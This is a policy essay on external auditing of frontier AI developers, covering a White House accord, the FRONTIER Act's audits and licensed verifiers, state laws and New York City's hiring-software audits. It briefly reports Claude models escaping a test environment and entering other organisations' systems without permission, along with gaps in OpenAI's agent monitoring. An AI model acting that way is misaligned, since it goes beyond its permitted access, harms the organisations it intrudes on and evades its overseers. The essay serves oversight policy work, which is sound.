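The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will test. If an auditor helps write those standards in January, it will be partly auditing its own work by spring, which the accountants' code calls a self-review threat. Otherwise, it will have agreed to a fee and a timetable without knowing how much it will have to test.

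The board committee may also start work too late to choose the auditor. Since 2002, US law has made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's financial auditor, so that managers can't pick a lenient one to examine their own accounts. Under the accord, a company that doesn't already have a safety committee can let its managers hire the auditor in December and convene the committee in January. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety".

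The accord also doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it leaves open who is qualified to do the assessments and how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope, test controls it had helped design, and issue a favourable report that customers mistook for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, and outside review of their work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from stricter rules on qualifications. The complaint is still right, because an auditor that sells the developer other services and sees only selected documents would satisfy the accord just as well as one with full access and no other ties.

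Even a good auditor would report to the board, and nobody outside the company has to act on the report. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A public promise has some legal force, because a company that announced an outside audit and never had one could face a lawsuit for deceiving its customers. States are already suing OpenAI over its safety claims. But the accord requires so little detail that it would be hard to break.

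The task force's leadership makes it an awkward judge of whether the companies keep their commitments. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Department of War's memo against Anthropic. If the task force criticised Anthropic's auditor, Anthropic would have reason to doubt Michael's neutrality, and its rivals would have reason to wonder whether they were getting easier treatment.

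The administration relies on the companies for information about failures. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the task force had told laboratories to report incidents and had warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The companies do disclose some embarrassing events. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. But a company can report only what it notices, and in 2026 outside reviewers from the evaluation group METR found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents.

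### The FRONTIER bill's yearly audit

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make audits compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill's duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

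| Developer | Threshold | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | None |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | A yearly audit of compliance with its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

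The safety framework is a public document in which a developer explains how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Auditors would check each year whether the developer did what it promised in the framework. A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with a demanding framework, although the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for all frameworks.

The bill forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, such as shares. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's result. These rules stop an obvious bribe, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year, as factories in Gujarat could.

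The auditor must get timely access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but the developer may make it work on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The developer has reason to do so, since a thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole model. However, an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend its opinion if the developer disputes it a year later. The bill requires the developer, but not the auditor, to keep the full report.

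The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must explain the redactions and give the full text to the under secretary of commerce who would administer the law. The public would at least know that something was missing, which the officials who watched Cruise's video did not know.

### Licensed assessors for the largest developers

A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a body that the under secretary licenses. The yearly auditor takes the developer's framework as given, whereas the IVO judges whether the framework, the company's management and its precautions are good enough. The precautions must ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than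 $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack largely on its own, or evading control.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but could cause a $100 billion disaster. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, which makes the expected harm $1 billion, but fails if the chance is 30%, which makes it $30 billion. Two honest IVOs could easily differ by that much, because there is no record of past disasters to calculate the probability from. The test also lets a developer offset a greater danger by predicting greater benefits. An IVO that wanted to keep its client could pass almost any model by choosing favourable estimates, and an outsider would find it hard to prove bad faith.

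The rules on reporting are stronger. An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't hold back a finding or present it to the government first in its own words, as Cruise could with the findings of the law firm it had hired. But the bill doesn't stop the IVO from showing the developer a draft, so regulations should require the IVO to keep its drafts. The IVO must also say in the report if it was denied any material access or information.

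After each report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing how it will fix the problems. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The IVO sends this opinion to the developer, which must pass it on to the under secretary within 30 days of the original report. It would be simpler and safer for the IVO to send it to both at once. If new information makes an earlier favourable finding invalid, the IVO must tell both the developer and the under secretary within seven days.

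A developer that blocked access or misled the government would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per day for each violation. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million. That is about a fifth of the average yearly revenue of a developer just above the $5 billion threshold, but a much smaller share of the largest companies' revenue.

### How an IVO gets and loses its licence

To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests, methods and staff. The under secretary would have to approve every element of the plan. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to regulations due 180 days after it becomes law. Those regulations must require IVOs to disclose their sources of funding.

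Most of that money would presumably come from the developers the IVOs assess, because each developer hires its own IVO. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need one, so an IVO might depend on a single client for nearly all its income. It would be independent of the industry in that no AI company owned it, but it could go out of business if that client stopped hiring it. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of auditors' independence, such an IVO scores 2 out of 3 for control.

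The threat of losing its licence pulls the other way. The under secretary must revoke a licence if:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading, or it failed to follow the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change compromised its independence from the industry;
- its methods became obsolete;
- it failed to meet its duties under the law; or
- the models it verified did not have adequate precautions.

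An IVO can escape the last ground by showing that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives it a reason to report weaknesses in writing. It may also lead to very long reports, because an IVO that lists every conceivable weakness will be safer than one that lists only the important ones.

Someone still has to discover when an IVO approves a model it should have failed. The U.S. House of Representatives bill partly addresses this by letting the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But it sets no minimum number of these assessments and doesn't require a different IVO to do them. If the under secretary ordered them only after a scandal, IVOs would have little reason to expect their work to be checked. The power would be much more useful if another IVO repeated a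 random fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat.

The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, even if the IVO had been careless. The only exception is where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The injured person would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

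The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares IVOs to accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as proof that auditors have a lot to lose. An IVO with immunity would have less to lose. The argument for immunity is that few firms would take the job without it, because one catastrophe could cost more than any assessor could pay or insure against. Capping damages at several times the IVO's yearly fee would address that concern while still penalizing carelessness. Either way, victims could sue the developer, which the immunity does not cover.

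### Who could stop a model

An IVO would have no power to stop a model. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. The secretary could also use this power without a referral, against any frontier developer.

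Suppose an IVO reached that conclusion on 1 March and referred it on 4 March, and the secretary served a provisional order on 5 March. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent. The order would take effect at once. The developer would have until 15 March to ask for a hearing, and if it asked on the last day, the secretary would have until 14 April to decide. The provisional order would expire on 19 April, 45 days after it began. To keep the model off after that, the secretary would have to issue a final order between 14 and 19 April. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable.

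If the secretary missed the deadline, the developer could switch the model back on. The secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts, or a final order without a provisional one in force. These limits protect developers from repeated temporary bans, but they make the secretary's power to keep a model switched off depend heavily on meeting one deadline.

The model stays off during the hearing, and the secretary has to prove that the evidence supports the order. But the hearing takes place before the secretary or an officer the secretary chooses. No court may suspend a provisional order, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. A customer therefore couldn't halt a shutdown with a quick court order, which is how Alegeus blocked the revocation of its website certificate. But the same rule would let a secretary with a grudge keep a company's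 main product offline for weeks before any judge examined the evidence. Developers can reasonably worry about this after the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic. A neutral hearing officer would reduce the danger without delaying the first order.

The bill would forbid anyone in the government, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That probably wouldn't have protected Anthropic, because the Department of War had called the company a supply chain risk rather than a catastrophic risk.

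The developer would still have to carry out the order. Penalties of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, should make it close a hosted service quickly. An order can also cover a single use or group of users, like California's ban on Waymo's cars on freeways. An order would do little about model weights that other people had already downloaded.

### Illinois, California, New York and Virginia

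None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses. If FRONTIER lapses, Obernolte or a colleague would have to introduce it again.

The bill's audits would take time to start even if Congress acted quickly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO, so even if the under secretary issued a licence on the day the rules came out, a developer could wait until August 2028. The yearly compliance audits could start sooner, in March 2028.

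States have moved faster, and Illinois went furthest in 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires frontier developers to have an independent outside audit every year. According to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on the bill, the act also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results.

California has started regulating AI auditors before requiring audits. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't make them undergo yearly audits. Two laws from 2026 could support a future requirement. One asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The other creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.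 A register would let California remove a dishonest auditor from the market, which an audit mandate alone can't do. Its effect on audit quality will depend on what auditors have to prove to register.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's 2025 law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not require yearly audits. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

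FRONTIER would override much of this by barring states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. Illinois's audit requirement would be an obvious target, although lawyers could argue over whether an existing duty is "new". California's register might survive because it regulates auditors instead of developers. The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and avoiding one would also keep the few qualified auditors from repeating the same examination for several states. But if the federal audits turned out to be weak, states couldn't add stronger ones, although their attorneys general could receive the reports and sue developers for penalties.

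### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has enforced an audit law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Before using it, the employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates.

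Suppose the furniture maker were in New York and its hiring agent selected 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women. For the main calculation, the auditor would divide the women's selection rate by the men's to get an impact ratio of 0.70. The auditor would do the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race. The law relies on publication to embarrass an employer whose tool has a low ratio. It doesn't ban the tool, and other laws deal with discrimination.

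The city's definition of an independent auditor resembles the FRONTIER bill's. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer whose recruiters glance at each score and then make the final choice may conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no report on an employer's website can't tell whether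 the employer is exempt, breaking the law or not using such software.

The city's enforcement did little to settle the question. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

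*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 people working under the law, found problems even where audits took place. The law was unclear about which tools it covered and who counted as independent, so auditors, vendors and employers largely worked out the answers among themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed.

Developers should find it harder to avoid FRONTIER in the way employers most often avoided New York's law. Its coverage depends on a developer's revenue and spending, which appear in its accounts, rather than on whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, which is a matter of opinion. The bill also requires developers to give auditors the access that New York's auditors lacked. But its enforcement has similar gaps, because the government would learn of most failures from the developers and the IVOs they had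 chosen.

### Too few auditors

Six of the richest AI companies have to hire auditors by the same date, Illinois requires yearly audits, and FRONTIER would add two more kinds of examination. It isn't clear who will do all this work. Desai argues that it needs both technical evaluators, who know how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and weigh evidence. Neither profession is automatically qualified to do the other's job. FRONTIER would let an IVO hire specialists for part of an assessment if the IVO remained responsible for the whole.

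The bill's requirement of independence from the AI industry could make the shortage worse. Many of the people who know how to test the largest models learned at the companies that build them. If the regulations excluded everyone who had worked for an AI company, the remaining assessors might be impartial but easy to mislead. Without any exclusions, though, an evaluator might soften a report on a past or future employer. A two- or three-year ban on assessing a former employer, and on joining a company one has just assessed, would keep most of the expertise available. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence.

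Audits of ordinary business agents may develop sooner, because more firms can do them. Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a firm's data controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every three months. The furniture maker could ask for such a certificate before renting another payment agent. It should also ask who chose the tests and whether they included a forged invoice.

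### What stays with the developer

The plans concentrate on audits and leave most of the other work where it is now.

| Function | White House accord | FRONTIER bill | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The developer | The developer, but the secretary of commerce can order a suspension | The employer or vendor |
| Audit log | The developer | The developer | The employer or vendor |
| Audit | An auditor the developer hires | Auditors the developer hires; the largest developers also need a licensed IVO | An auditor the employer or vendor hires |
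| Failure attribution | The developer | The developer, though the government can order an assessment after an incident | No rule |

FRONTIER would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Incidents include the theft of a model's weights, actual catastrophic harm and "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. Anthropic might have counted its four cases of models entering other organisations' systems as losses of control, while another developer might call such a case a badly configured test and not report it.

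Members of the public, including companies whose systems a model had entered, could also report incidents. Their reports would be a useful second source, but the under secretary would have to review only the developers' reports and could ignore the rest. If the under secretary also had to review any intrusion reported by its victim, developers would take a greater risk by staying silent.

The bill is weakest on logs. It gives auditors access to a developer's records but doesn't specify which records the developer must create, how long it must keep them before an audit, or how to protect them from later changes. The five-year storage rule for IVOs' work covers their reports and supporting material. An IVO that arrived four months after an incident could find that the developer had deleted the model's activity logs on schedule, as the operator did in the false-invoice case. The under secretary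 could close much of this gap without a new law, because the minimum requirements for safety frameworks must already cover how developers respond to incidents. They could require developers to seal a copy of the logs on the day an incident comes to light and give the copy's hash to the IVO.
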